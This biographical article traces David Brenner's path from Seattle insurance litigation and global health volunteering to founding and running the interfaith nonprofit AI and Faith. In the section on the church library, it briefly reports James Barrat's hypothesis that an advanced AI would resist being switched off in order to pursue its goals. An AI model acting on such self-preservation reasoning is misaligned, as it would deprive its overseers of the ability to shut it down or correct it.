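# David Brenner: from Seattle litigation lawyer to founder of AI and Faith

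## Legal career and volunteer work in global health

David Brenner is a retired American lawyer who founded AI and Faith, a Seattle-based interfaith nonprofit, and chaired its board as of autumn 2025. The organization brings believers from several religions into debates on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), and they cooperate without merging or setting aside their beliefs.

Brenner came to this work late, after a career in insurance law. He graduated from Stanford University and UC Berkeley's law school and practised for 35 years in Seattle and Washington DC, according to the biography printed with *Community and Insights Shared in our Seattle Experts Dinner in September*, a post he wrote for AI and Faith in 2025. The length of his career is a little uncertain, because the author's biography under AI and Faith's launch announcement, apparently published in 2018, is evidently Brenner's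 and gives 25 years. By about 2020 the figure was 35, in almost identical wording, so the earlier number looks more like a mistake or an old biography than a different way of counting.

Most of the detail comes from Brenner himself. The fullest account is *Faith at Work Over the Life Course*, a draft autobiographical essay from about 2020 in which he looks back on his working life as a religious believer. He repeated some of it in a 2023 podcast interview, published in the Beatrice Institute's *transcript for episode 84*. The interviewer, Gretchen Huizinga, disclosed at the start that she sits on AI and Faith's board. Both settings are friendly, and the essay is religious testimony, so Brenner focuses on the episodes that came to matter to him spiritually and says little about decades of ordinary legal practice.

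### Insurance disputes and risk management

Brenner writes that for 30 years he "litigated difficult insurance claims on behalf of policyholders". Lawyers call this policyholder-side work. A business buys insurance to cover certain losses, or to pay for its defence if somebody sues it. If the insurer decides that a loss isn't covered, the business can accept the refusal, negotiate, or sue, and the policyholder's lawyer represents it against the insurer.

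Such cases depend largely on the policy's wording. In an American court, the policyholder normally has to show that the policy covers the loss, and the insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies. If a phrase has two reasonable readings, courts generally prefer the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the policy.

Suppose a company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and a faulty update wipes out a month of bookings. The clinics sue for $2 million in lost income. The company's insurer refuses to help because the policy covers damage to "tangible property", and a deleted booking is not tangible. The company's lawyer in the insurance dispute might argue that the clinics could not use their computers while the records were missing, that computers are tangible, and that the policy counts loss of use as damage. If that reading is at least reasonable, the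 insurer may have to pay.

Risk management, which might have kept the software company out of court, means finding what could go wrong in a business, then reducing the danger, insuring against it or limiting liability for it by contract. The company could have tested the update on a copy of the data and kept backups. It could have bought a policy for software failures instead of one for fires and broken pipes, or added a contract clause limiting what it owed any group of customers to a year's fees. If those fees were $150,000, a court that upheld the clause would have reduced a $2 million claim to that amount.

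The two activities sometimes conflict, as they did in a Seattle dispute in which Brenner has no known part. In the late 1990s many organisations paid to repair computers that stored years as two digits and might have failed on January 1, 2000. The Port of Seattle, the public body that runs the city's harbour and main airport, made such repairs, as a risk manager would advise, and sought reimbursement under insurance policies issued for 1997 and 1998. It relied on a "sue and labor" clause, a provision from marine insurance under which an insurer refunds what a policyholder spends to prevent a covered loss. Business Insurance's *Court denies coverage in Y2K sue and labor suit* (2002) reports that the court ruled against the Port, which had to bear the cost itself. Laurence Eisenstein, a partner at a policyholder firm in Washington DC, conceded that the ruling might discourage other claims because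 it came from a state that usually favours policyholders.

In the Beatrice Institute interview, Brenner recalled working "increasingly with technology companies" through the 2000s and into the 2010s, on matters that included cybersecurity and web liability (a company's legal exposure for what happens on or through its website). He also organised many courses on technology risk for other lawyers, as part of the continuing legal education that most US states require lawyers to take to keep their licences. After he turned to AI, he and David Heiner of Microsoft put together a course on the subject, which AI and Faith announced with the King County Bar Association.

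Published accounts of Brenner's career describe his litigation in general terms, without naming his firm or any trial or client. They don't show how prominent a litigator he was, how often he won, or what proportion of his cases reached a courtroom (most civil disputes in the United States settle first). Brenner calls the practice "successful but stressful" and offers little other assessment of it.

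In *AI's Wrestling Match with the Law*, an April 2025 essay for AI and Faith, Brenner wrote that lawyers ultimately sell experience, meaning years of handling one area of law and the advice and arguments that come out of it. He described drafting as slow work, made harder by readers with short attention spans, and finding evidence as a search for "smoking guns" in enormous piles of documents. The move from paper to digital files over the previous 30 years, roughly the span of his practice, had already changed how lawyers did both.

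Brenner's legal work seems to have prepared him only partly for the ethics of AI. He thinks it gave him "a solid background" in the risks of technology, and for some purposes that seems right. A lawyer who spends decades on insurance claims sees products after they have failed and learns to ask who pays. But a lawyer managing risk works for the client. He considers harm to other people mainly where the law or an angry customer can make the client bear the cost, and his job is not to ask whether the client ought to be making the product. Brenner made a similar distinction in 2023, when he told Huizinga that his legal work had dealt with "a set of business questions" about how to move ahead with technology without getting snagged, and that when he stopped practising he wanted "something a little more foundational".

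### The Washington Global Health Alliance

That wish predated his interest in AI. Around 2000, Brenner went to a reunion of his Stanford Christian fellowship, where many people were reading Bob Buford, an author who urged successful professionals to spend the later part of their lives moving "from success to significance". Brenner and some of the others thought the slogan set up a false choice, because people could also find significance in their careers. He still drew up a five-year plan to leave the law. Starting a few years later, he went to three Laity Lodge Leadership Forums, where about 200 prominent people from business, politics, media and culture discussed faith and work. The other guests' wealth dazzled him at first, and he privately called them "Christians with Jets", but then his interest in success began to fade.

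In 2008 Brenner's colleagues at his law firm asked him to chair its service to nonprofits, alongside his litigation. In that role he attended a meeting about the Washington Global Health Alliance, a new umbrella group for organisations in Washington State that worked on health in poorer countries. The Alliance officially launched on October 24 of that year, before 275 business and global health leaders at a Chamber of Commerce conference in the town of Cle Elum, according to PATH's *Washington Global Health Alliance announces official launch* (2008). PATH is the health nonprofit that housed the Alliance's staff. This may have been the meeting Brenner remembers, since he also describes a conference full of civic leaders and a newly appointed director, but he gives no date or place.

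Brenner does remember a talk by William Foege, a celebrated epidemiologist who had helped lead the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Foege told the largely secular audience that "until 50 years ago global health was medical missions". He was tracing the field back to the missionary doctors Brenner had admired since childhood.

Brenner approached the director, offered to do the Alliance's legal work and mentioned the large church he attended. He writes that his firm got the work, but that the church interested the director more, because the Alliance wanted a connection with religious communities and needed volunteers to build one. PATH named the director as Lisa Cohen, and her readiness to look for partners in unlikely places fits what she said later. In *Q&A*, an interview for the development news service Devex (Cheney, 2016), she argued that alliances keep organisations from competing over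 their own pots of money and "expose us to new ways of approaching problems".

The Alliance's first board drew its members from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the University of Washington's Department of Global Health, a cancer research centre, two infectious disease institutes and several similar bodies. None of the members PATH listed was a religious organisation, although World Vision, which Brenner calls the largest faith-oriented relief and development agency in the world, had offices a short drive from Seattle. By Brenner's account, the Gates Foundation and World Vision were not talking to each other, and World Vision became involved with the Alliance only later.

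Brenner helped launch the Alliance's Faith and Services Committee. He was sure from the start that it had to be interfaith, and he co-chaired it with a Muslim doctor and a Jewish prosthetics expert, neither of whom he names. The committee partnered with major hospitals and with congregations across the region. In the 2023 interview, Brenner said the congregations included the area's largest mosque, its largest synagogue and a very large Presbyterian church.

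The committee's task was to work out good practice for sending volunteer doctors and nurses abroad on short health and disaster-relief missions. These trips often last only a week or two, and some of their problems are predictable. A surgeon may fly home before a patient's complications appear. Volunteers may duplicate what a local clinic already does, or bring equipment that nobody there can repair. Like Brenner's legal work, the job involved thinking through likely failures in advance. Brenner's recollections are the only account of the committee found so far, and he does not report what guidance it settled on, how many missions used it, or whether patients fared better.

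Brenner says he had felt for two decades that he was bad at talking about his religion, and he was surprised to find it easy in the group. The members were working "shoulder to shoulder" for the health of mothers and children, and they talked easily about why each of them cared. Until then, most of his nonprofit clients had been churches, often in disputes that involved what he calls "Christians behaving badly", and these cases had not improved Christianity's reputation at his law firm. His partners were intrigued to see Jews, Muslims and Christians working companionably with scientists from prestigious secular institutions.

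By 2023 Brenner had drawn a general lesson from the experience. He told Huizinga that people of different religions can get a good deal done if a third party supplies the structure and the topic is one they can discuss respectfully and care about because of their values. In his own case, the Alliance had supplied the structure and the topic was global health. He added that secular institutions "will listen better" when the major religions work side by side and press the points on which they agree. Nobody had to compromise their beliefs to take part. Brenner valued that freedom in itself and said he would find it deeply frustrating to work without it.

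The first half of this is plausible and modest. A practical job gives people something to talk about other than doctrine, and the committee's members had reasons to help sick children that did not depend on who was right about God. The tactical half has less evidence behind it. Brenner infers it from a single committee, and by his own account the Alliance's director wanted religious partners before the committee existed. The example therefore does not show that a united front of religions would persuade a secular audience that had not asked to hear from them. Huizinga raised this difficulty in the same conversation, remarking that believers had found it "very, very difficult to get a seat at the table" in discussions of AI.

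### Leaving the law

The committee also delayed Brenner's departure from the firm. He found the combination of legal and volunteer work so energising that the five-year plan "quietly slipped past ten". The global health work came to what he calls a natural close some years into the 2010s, and around the same time he decided that he had earned enough. He then put himself on "a glide path out of the law".

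No source gives the date Brenner stopped practising law. He says he no longer had billable hours when he became interested in AI, around 2017. The 2018 launch announcement, which he wrote, still described him as a Seattle attorney, as did the biography attached to his essay about two years later, though lawyers can keep the title and the licence long after they stop practising. In November 2019, The Columbian's news story *Faith groups reckon with artificial intelligence* called him "a retired lawyer". Most likely, he had given up daily practice by 2017 and some descriptions of him were slow to reflect the change.

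Once his time was his own, Brenner looked for what he called "bridgebuilders", people or institutions that could reach across the political and cultural quarrels dividing American evangelicals. The best he found were the magazine *Christianity Today* and the National Association of Evangelicals, which he valued for their analytical ability and the range of people they attracted. He decided to get to know such organisations better, but had not yet chosen a subject of his own.

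## How AI and Faith was founded, 2017–2018

### A book in the church library

Brenner came across his subject by accident, on a library shelf at University Presbyterian, his large church beside the University of Washington. The librarian had displayed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book about the dangers of advanced AI. Barrat argues that machines could match human intelligence in as little as a decade and then surpass it, and that they would have survival drives much like ours. The usual argument for such drives is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. People might then have to compete with a more cunning rival.

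In the 2023 Beatrice Institute interview, Brenner recalled thinking, "That's silly." The technology risks he handled as a lawyer had not included machines with aims of their own. Then he saw the names of Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the back cover and decided he should "pay a little more attention".

His memory of the book isn't exact. In the interview he called it "Man's Final Invention?", and *Means and Ends for AI and for Faith*, an unsigned AI and Faith essay from autumn 2019 that he apparently wrote, calls it "Our Final Solution". The publisher's page for Barrat's book cites a recommendation from Musk but none from Gates. The library's copy may have had a different cover, or Brenner may have added Gates from his later reading. Linda Kinstler writes in *Can Silicon Valley find God?*, a 2021 New York Times essay based partly on interviews with Brenner, that the book startled him into reading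 everything he could about AI, including what Gates, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had written.

Brenner says the endorsements got him past his first reaction before he had weighed Barrat's argument. The organisation's first documents contain little of that argument and deal mainly with dignity, work and privacy.

According to Kinstler, Brenner found the vision of the future in Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* both false and blasphemous. Harari, an Israeli historian, describes a possible future in which godlike beings replace humans, algorithms run the world and a "data religion" supersedes both humanism and the older faiths. Followers of this religion would value anything, including a person, by what it contributes to data processing. Many Christians would understand Brenner's objection, since they believe that people have worth because God made them in his image, however badly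 they compare with a computer.

In 2023 Brenner called Harari's history of humanity compelling, and he accepted its main idea, that humans can organise as no other animal can because they tell stories about who they are. But he thought the technology industry's story was young compared with the 4,000-year-old one in the Bible.

Brenner had been looking for people who could build bridges between quarrelling evangelicals, and now he wanted an organisation that would do the same for religion and the technology industry. Kinstler describes it as intended to be a moderating force that would keep technology workers from thinking they had to reinvent morality and help them resist the pull of unlimited profit.

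### Two churches and two mosques

Brenner and some others first tried the idea out on churchgoers, through a couple of programmes that matched AI issues with questions of faith. They held these at University Presbyterian and at a church on the edge of Amazon's Seattle campus. The second church was probably Union Church, the only other church among the organisations that later founded the consortium. Brenner says the response was "really positive", but he gives no dates or attendance figures, and people who choose to attend a church discussion about AI are likely to respond well to it.

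The congregations also looked for members who knew about AI and found "quite a few people," Brenner wrote in AI and Faith's 2018 launch post. Seattle has a reputation as the least churchgoing city in America, but Brenner pointed out that many of its data professionals come from countries where religion is deeply rooted. He and his collaborators recruited churchgoing professors at the University of Washington, then people in technology and clergy who led congregations.

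When Brenner approached two major mosques in the area, he found them "already way ahead of him", in Kinstler's words. Their members often knew more than he did about the harm AI had already done. Yasmin Ali, a computer scientist and early member of the Muslim Association of Puget Sound, told Kinstler that "Muslims are being profiled", so the subject mattered deeply to them. Brenner had started from two books about the future, but these congregations were already worried about surveillance. The contrast suggests that, theology aside, an interfaith group benefits from its members' different experiences of the technology.

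### Faith Perspectives on AI

The founders first went public as Faith Perspectives on AI, a consortium of seven Seattle-area organisations. AI and Faith's *Announcing the Formation of “Faith Perspectives on AI”* is undated and unsigned, but it cites a "recent" New York Times column from October 25, 2017. The founders also noted that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit set up by large technology companies to discuss the responsible use of AI, had "very recently" found its first executive director, which happened that same month. So they most likely wrote the announcement in the last weeks of 2017.

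They argued that AI's benefits had to be weighed against risks to human dignity, free will, privacy, the value of work, social and economic equality, "and even potentially human freedom". They thought the danger was new because people had never before made things that could both approximate human thought and develop their own ways of thinking, which humans might be unable to analyze.

The founders gave no worked example, but a bank that uses software to approve loans would serve as one. An applicant gives up a good deal of privacy to be assessed. The software may count her neighbourhood against her, which makes an existing inequality worse, and perhaps nobody at the bank can explain why it turned her down. Free will is an odd addition to this list. Software can manipulate people's choices, but whether humans have free will at all is an old philosophical question that no product will settle.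 The founders didn't separate the practical worries from the philosophical ones, and they may not have wanted to, since they thought religion had most to offer on the philosophical ones.

They called the Partnership on AI "ambitious and appropriate" but said that it lacked voices from the broader faith community. Of its 20 or so partners besides the founding companies, they found only one with a religious orientation, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, which is Jesuit.

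The count seems to be low. In its press release that October, the Partnership on AI welcomed 21 new partners, who joined 32 existing ones, so the founders may have looked only at the new group. The complaint holds up for that group, which included Amnesty International, the Association for Computing Machinery, the chipmaker Nvidia and the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. None of the new partners besides the Markkula Center had an obvious religious connection. In a review of 2018, AI and Faith repeated the complaint about the Partnership, which by then had more than 70 partners, but granted that many people inside those organisations doubtless had a personal faith. That narrows the complaint considerably, because it means believers were probably already taking part, though nobody had invited them to speak as believers. AI and Faith later joined the Partnership itself.

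The founders then quoted Harari as writing that scripture doesn't address genetic engineering or AI, and that most priests, rabbis and muftis don't understand recent science. Their main reply was that Harari should have looked beyond clergy. Around Seattle, they wrote, "hundreds if not thousands" of sophisticated technology professionals were religious and could supply the knowledge that clergy lacked. They added that religious thinkers had spent recent decades on bioengineering, pharmaceuticals and human enhancement.

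This is a good answer to the charge of ignorance, even though the founders gave no source for their number. It is a weaker answer to the objection about scripture, because a churchgoing engineer may understand machine learning well and still find nothing in the Bible that helps with it. Brenner took up that larger argument elsewhere.

Seven organisations put their names to the announcement:

- the Muslim Association of Puget Sound, in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters
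- Temple De Hirsch Sinai, a Seattle synagogue
- University Presbyterian Church
- Union Church
- Seattle Pacific University's School of Business and Economics
- TheoTech, a Christian technology company
- the University of Washington's Comparative Religion Program

The group was rather Christian for an interfaith consortium. Two of the seven were churches, Seattle Pacific is a Christian university, and TheoTech's founder, Chris Lim, served at Union Church, according to the biography on Speaker Deck. The other three were a Muslim organisation, a Jewish one, and an academic programme that studies religion without promoting any. The list included no Hindu or Buddhist organisation, although many of the immigrant engineers Brenner had in mind come from Asia. In the launch post a few months later, Brenner wrote that the founders all wanted to diversify as quickly as possible, "especially to include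 eastern traditions".

The membership soon changed. The founders were already talking to Seattle University, another Jesuit institution, about becoming an eighth partner. In August 2019, Brenner wrote an invitation, published as Seattle Presbytery's *AI and Faith*, that listed eight institutions as the organization's creators. The list included Seattle University and the Iman Center, a second Muslim congregation, but not TheoTech. An initiative on global Christianity run by Jim Wellman, who also chaired the Comparative Religion Program, had taken the University of Washington's place. Brenner was listing the current partners, so the 2017 announcement is a better guide to the original ones.

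The announcement named three people to contact: Bruce Baker, Brenner and Salah Dandan. Baker taught business ethics at Seattle Pacific and had been a senior Microsoft executive, according to biographies that AI and Faith published later. He was also an ordained Presbyterian minister, and Brenner was a Presbyterian too. Dandan, a lawyer like Brenner, worked on technology and intellectual property and sat on the board of the Muslim Association of Puget Sound. None of the three was an AI researcher. The founders said they were still assembling an advisory team of data and ethics experts from their member organisations. They were also discussing taking part in the Tech Policy Lab's "Diverse Voices" process, in which people from groups that policymakers tend to overlook comment on draft papers about technology.

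### Why Brenner wanted several religions

Brenner opened the group to other religions, although he knew the churches best and his first two audiences were Christian. His practical reason came from the global health committee, from which he had learned that secular institutions listen more readily to religions that work together. The founders gave the same reason in 2017, writing that cooperation had "greatly amplified" the faith community's voice. Kinstler agreed that they had a better chance of making an impact if they did not adhere to any particular creed.

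His other reason was that members could speak fully from their own faith. When Huizinga asked him in the Beatrice Institute interview what Christianity in particular could add, he talked about grace, love and the power of the Holy Spirit to change people's hearts. He said he could have given the same answer in a "full-throated way" at a meeting of all the group's experts, without having to "dummy any of this down". He also enjoyed the conversations. He had been amazed by how far the Jewish and Muslim research fellows agreed that ethics should rest on a system of law, which his own account of Christianity does not emphasize.

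In the launch post, Brenner had set out rules that protect this freedom. The group presupposed "some basic common values, not common theology". It would not speak with a single voice, and it was open to scholars and data professionals who had no religion but thought believers should have a place in the debate.

The two reasons conflict. Secular institutions are supposed to listen because the religions agree, but a group that declines to take joint positions can't offer them much agreement. An official who asked AI and Faith whether a government should permit some kind of surveillance might get five thoughtful answers and no position. If Brenner had a solution, it was to keep the common message small. He told Huizinga that the members' "main point working together" was that religions, their leaders and the believers who build technology all belong in the discussion. People of very different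 faiths can agree on that, but it leaves open what they would say in the discussion.

### Dating the foundation

Published founding dates differ. Kinstler gives 2017. In his essay of about 2020, Brenner wrote that the idea became clearer to him in 2017 but that he joined others to create AI and Faith "two years ago", which implies 2018. West Side Presbyterian Church's *Getting Our (Biblical) Story Straight on AI and Christian Discipleship* (2024), a notice for a class Brenner was leading, also gives 2018.

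In *AI&F’s Evolving Leadership*, an AI and Faith notice apparently from summer 2022, Brenner wrote that the organisation was approaching five years since its launch and "four years as a corporation". That puts its launch in the second half of 2017 and its incorporation about a year later.

AI and Faith announced that it had filed papers as a Washington nonprofit corporation on October 17, "after a year of organizing". The notice doesn't give the year, but it lists applying for federal tax exemption as the next step. The Internal Revenue Service granted the exemption on December 19, 2018, two months after AI and Faith applied. The filing must therefore date from October 2018, and organising must have begun around October 2017, shortly before the Faith Perspectives announcement.

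A wider community of AI professionals, ethicists and theologians first met in January 2018. In its review of that year, AI and Faith described this meeting as the moment it "came to be". The early members dropped the name Faith Perspectives on AI at about the same time. In the autumn 2019 essay, AI and Faith said the members had chosen the new name twenty months earlier, or roughly the start of 2018, because they liked its suggestion of unlikely bedfellows.

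Brenner and others started AI and Faith in late 2017 and made it a legal entity on October 17, 2018. It is also fair to date the founding to 2018 by counting from the first full meeting, as the organisation itself once did.

The first board consisted of the three contacts from the announcement, with Brenner as president, and Daniel Rasmus as secretary. By the end of 2018 the group had 26 "Founding Experts", its name for individual members who joined early. That December it helped hold a public event, Seattle Pacific University's *Technology Faith Unconference*, which Brenner planned with Rasmus, Lim and the university's librarian, Michael Paulus. An unconference has no programme set in advance, so the first session after coffee was 45 minutes for welcoming people and choosing topics.

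## Running AI and Faith: roles, collaborators and methods

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, opened its report on the December 2018 unconference with the question of whether a computer could become God. In that opening, Chris Lim of TheoTech said that AI could fit the Book of Revelation's Antichrist "hand-in-glove", though he was neither convinced of the link nor ready to rule it out. AI and Faith reposted the story.

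Judging by Seattle Pacific University's *Technology and Faith Unconference Notes* (2018), most of the day's discussion was less apocalyptic. One group discussed a church inside the online game platform Roblox, which had 16,000 members and needed two services, partly to keep the server from crashing. Others talked about bias in training data, or whether you would invite an AI to church. One participant said that people in Boeing's project reviews asked what a successful project would do for the company, and suggested also asking what it might do to them.

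In a session on ethics, participants asked what religion adds to the many existing ethical frameworks. They mentioned the soul, the golden rule and a universe with a purpose. A more modest suggestion was that believers bring different motivations, and that this "might just be all there is". If so, religion may be useful to an engineer mainly as a reason to act on principles that secular colleagues already share. Much of Brenner's later method depends on people acting on such shared principles.

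### Chair and "de facto executive director"

From the start, Brenner led the board of AI and Faith and was also, in his own words, the group's "de facto executive director". In most nonprofits, the board hires an executive director to run daily operations and then oversees that person's work. When one volunteer does both jobs, the board is less independent, but a small group with no money for staff may have little choice.

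By 2022 Brenner wanted to give up the second job. He almost certainly wrote AI and Faith's undated *AI&F’s Evolving Leadership* in August 2022, because in it he places Kinstler's 2021 essay "last summer" and says he will step back on September 1. He wrote that he had known for two years that the group needed more people to run it. Volunteers now led each of its teams: Emily Wenger edited the articles, Thomas Arnold ran programmes, Ben Olsen and Nicoleta Acatrinei recruited new people, Thomas Osborn handled communications and Mark Graves coordinated the research fellows.

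Brenner then took a three-month sabbatical, and AI and Faith brought in a coordinator, Lewis Going, to direct its correspondence. The central job remained open, and Brenner was looking for someone to do it unpaid for 15 to 20 hours a month. He hoped the board could fund a position later.

That took almost three years. In April 2025 the Murdock Trust, a foundation, awarded AI and Faith a staffing grant of $360,000, according to Brenner's *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F's Strong 2025* (AI and Faith, 2025). The board considered more than 60 applicants from the United States and several other countries and chose Greg Cootsona, who started as the first executive director on October 1. AI and Faith announced that Cootsona taught comparative religion at California State University, Chico, and had directed or co-directed grants worth $4.6 million. He is also a Presbyterian minister, from the same denomination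 as Brenner.

Brenner calls the post full-time, but Cootsona apparently kept other work. *Greg Cootsona, MDiv ’91, Brings Faith into the AI Conversation*, a Princeton Theological Seminary profile written after his appointment, describes him as still teaching at the university and serving as an associate pastor.

The trust is paying the grant over three years in shrinking instalments, so AI and Faith would need to raise more from other sources each year to maintain its spending. In the year-end appeal *Will You Help Us Move Strong into 2026 with our Vital Mission?* (2025), Brenner reported $359,000 in grants for the director and research projects, and $92,000 from individual donors towards $130,000 of other expenses. About 80% of this money therefore came from grants for particular purposes.

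Brenner most likely still chairs AI and Faith's board in late 2026. He signed the organisation's *2026 Missional AI Summit Features Strong Focus on Responsibility* (2026) as board chair, probably that spring, since he was looking forward to an event "this summer". The organisation's directory, *Our Experts*, still listed him as chair in August 2026. His biographies have carried outdated titles before, but there is no sign of a successor.

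### Members and how Brenner found them

AI and Faith calls its members experts. It had 26 in late 2018, almost 80 by 2021, over 100 in ten countries by August 2022, and 130 in 2023. Its directory listed 223 in August 2026.

These figures reflect Brenner's reach as a recruiter more than how much the members do. The directory includes advisers who may only give an occasional talk, as well as fellows whom Brenner asked in 2022 to contribute six to eight hours a month. At the end of 2025 he counted 18 research fellows and several dozen people on the operating teams, so active members are probably well under half of the total.

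Brenner often recruited people by contacting them himself. Lewis McMurran had co-written a report on the future of work for Washington State, and a member of AI and Faith wrote about it in the newsletter. Brenner then contacted McMurran, who joined and later sat on the board. In AI and Faith's *Featured Interview* with him, McMurran guessed that most members had joined in much the same way. Brenda Ng, who had worked on Microsoft's first Xbox, joined earlier. In her *Featured Interview*, she told Brenner that she joined at the "fledgling meetings in 2018" because the debate on AI lacked a sense of responsibility.

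Gretchen Huizinga sought out the group after her husband read about it in the Seattle Times. She called acquaintances in California, who referred her to Brenner in Seattle. She became a research fellow and board member. She also hosted a podcast for Microsoft Research and, according to Seattle Pacific University, interviewed more than a hundred scientists on it.

The religious mix broadened more slowly. In 2022 Brenner was still advertising for advisers from "non-Christian faith traditions". The six other directors he thanked at the end of 2025 included two rabbis, Harris Bor and Daniel Weiner. Salah Dandan, the Muslim lawyer from the first board, was not among them but remained a research fellow.

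AI and Faith's founders had criticised the Partnership on AI for leaving out religious voices, but the organisation joined it, most likely in spring 2022. The complaint continued, with Huizinga's remark about the missing seat at the table coming a year later. By the end of 2025 the Partnership had invited AI and Faith to name someone to a new steering committee on AI and human connection, and Neylan McBaine took the place. Brenner called his organisation the only "overtly faith-oriented" one among 130 partners. The word "overtly" is needed because the founders had once counted the Markkula Center as religious too.

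### The levers of faith

Brenner calls his method the "levers of faith". In the Beatrice Institute interview he described a large lever and a small one. The large lever is the world's believers, whom technology companies want as customers. He estimated that three quarters of humanity follow one of five major religions. Many of them also vote in democracies, and many trust clergy who can speak for them. The small lever is the believers who work at technology companies, who are far fewer but "right there at the engine".

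Believers have difficulty influencing companies as customers, because companies respond to customers who might leave, and most believers won't leave over a product's ethics. Suppose a phone maker with 100 million customers starts scanning every face in their photographs. By Brenner's estimate, 75 million of those customers are religious, but most of them haven't heard of the scanning, and the rest disagree about whether it is wrong. If one in a thousand of the religious customers changes phones, the company loses 75,000 customers, which may be too few for it to notice.

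To have more effect, believers would need to know about the scanning, agree that it was wrong and act together. AI and Faith can help inform them, but its rule against speaking with a single voice makes it difficult to help them agree or act together. It is also an educational nonprofit that, as Brenner stressed, does not lobby. AI and Faith tries to reach clergy, who may be better placed to organise people. At the World Evangelical Alliance's 2025 assembly in Seoul, it ran a seven-hour workshop with 13 teachers from six countries.

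An engineer on the photo team could object before the company released the feature. Brenner tried to reach people like her through faith employee resource groups, which are company-recognised groups organised around religious belief. He said they grew out of diversity programmes that already had groups for race, gender and sexual orientation, and that companies generally want one umbrella group for all religions. Ben Christensen, a contributing fellow at AI and Faith, co-founded one such interfaith group at the software company SAP.

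Brenner added that the Constitution requires employers to accommodate religion. For private companies, the duty actually comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and it concerns things like prayer breaks and holy days. It gives employees no say over what the company makes, so a faith group that wants to influence products has to rely on persuasion.

The groups hold a large conference in Washington DC each year. By 2023 AI and Faith had provided panels and workshops there for three years, on how employees can get from a religious belief to an ethical position on their work. Brenner's approach has roughly three steps. Employees first decide whether they think a product is acceptable, and why. Next they compare their reasons with the company's and question any that seem weak. Then they offer support to the company's ethics officers, who Brenner thinks are in "a tough spot" because they have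 to reconcile ethics with profit.

One of Brenner's examples was an algorithm for human resources. Such an algorithm might rank job applicants and mark down anyone who has been out of work for a year. An engineer whose religion teaches her to honour her parents might notice that this penalises people who stopped work to nurse a dying father. If she found that the company had promised to treat applicants fairly, she could ask the ethics officer whether anyone had tested the rule on carers. This would give the officer a specific problem to take to the managers, and she wouldn't have to persuade anybody of her theology.

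This seems the more promising approach, but it is also weaker than it sounds. The engineer may work on something harmless, or her manager may overrule her. People at the 2018 unconference wondered whether such groups were "not really activists, just social groups", although they also thought that employees and social pressure influenced technology companies more than governments did. Even committed members may keep the group separate from their jobs. McMurran, who worked in financial services, said that AI and Faith was "somewhat siloed" in his life and did not necessarily affect his job.

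### Allies at Microsoft and the Vatican

In 2025, Ben Olsen, the volunteer who had helped run AI and Faith's recruiting, and Glen Weyl, another of its advisers, launched an initiative at Microsoft called Technology for Religious Empowerment. It works with major religious organisations to find out what their communities want from technology. Nina Lutz, an intern at Microsoft Research, studied how religious leaders see AI. Microsoft also planned a four-week hackathon in which developers would build applications proposed by faith organisations, including one from AI and Faith. The initiative also led to a panel at the Washington conference.

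Brenner credits the two men's "longstanding efforts" for all this, and he is probably right that it would not have happened without believers or their allies inside the company. His evidence is that Microsoft is listening, but he gives no example of a product that the company changed or withdrew. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to learn what billions of potential customers want, so the size of that market may have helped.

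Microsoft employees had worked with Brenner before. David Heiner, then a senior strategy analyst at the company, co-chaired the King County Bar Association course on AI. AI and Faith's notice about the course is undated, but it calls Brenner a "Founding Expert", which suggests the course took place in one of the group's first few years. AI and Faith wrote that the organisers expected governments to need new laws to secure AI's benefits, and lawyers to need some psychology, sociology and anthropology to draft and apply them. Three AI and Faith members, Bruce Baker, Nathan Colaner and Michael Paulus, taught on the course. Brenner was using his existing professional network, and lawyers advise the companies that both of his levers are meant to influence.

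Microsoft also donated office software to AI and Faith in 2022, and Weyl later helped advise the board on strategy and finance. These ties give Brenner unusual access for the head of a small nonprofit, but they could make it awkward for AI and Faith to criticise the company, though there is no evidence that the group has avoided doing so.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, became an adviser to AI and Faith in autumn 2024, giving it a link to the Vatican. Brenner calls him the architect of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose principles include transparency, accountability and privacy. Microsoft and IBM were the first technology companies to sign it, according to GeekWire's *Stay human*, which covered Benanti's 2024 visit to Seattle. On that trip he joined Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for a discussion with the company's employees.

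Benanti returned to Seattle in September 2025 and joined Brenner and about thirty experts and friends for dinner at a house near Microsoft's main campus. Benanti told the group that Pope Leo's election had raised expectations of the Vatican's work on AI ethics, and Olsen described the new initiative at Microsoft. Cootsona also attended, a month before he started work. Brenner later wrote for AI and Faith that meeting in person lets shared work turn into lasting friendships, much as he had found on the global health committee.

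Thomas Arnold, a researcher at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Lab, took AI and Faith's work to academic audiences. His programmes team looked for conferences where the group should have a speaker. In 2025 he joined a panel as its programme lead at Harvard Divinity School's *Humanity Meets AI Symposium*, alongside Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT.

Brenner has also spent time with developers of religious apps, another group of believers who build technology. The Missional AI Summit, a mainly evangelical gathering, drew over 650 people to Santa Clara in 2026 to discuss products such as Bible chatbots and prayer prompts. In his report for AI and Faith, Brenner praised a much stronger emphasis on responsibility than in earlier years, but he wanted the next summits to include ways of measuring it. Three of the keynote speakers had ties to AI and Faith, so his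 review was not fully independent. One of them, Trish Shaw, had worked with Quintin McGrath on a framework for trustworthy religious apps. Brenner admitted in 2025 that religious developers find it as hard as secular ones to slow down for quality.

### Religious Voices and Responsible AI

AI and Faith's most direct attempt to reach ordinary believers is a pair of free courses, one for evangelical Christians and one for Muslims. It developed them with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and the two organisations set out their plans in the institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). They wanted to give pastors, imams and religious teachers material on AI that they could adapt for their congregations, and to help those congregations take part in policy debates.

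The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from advanced AI, paid for the work. Brenner put the shared grant at almost $500,000 but didn't say how the partners divided it. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

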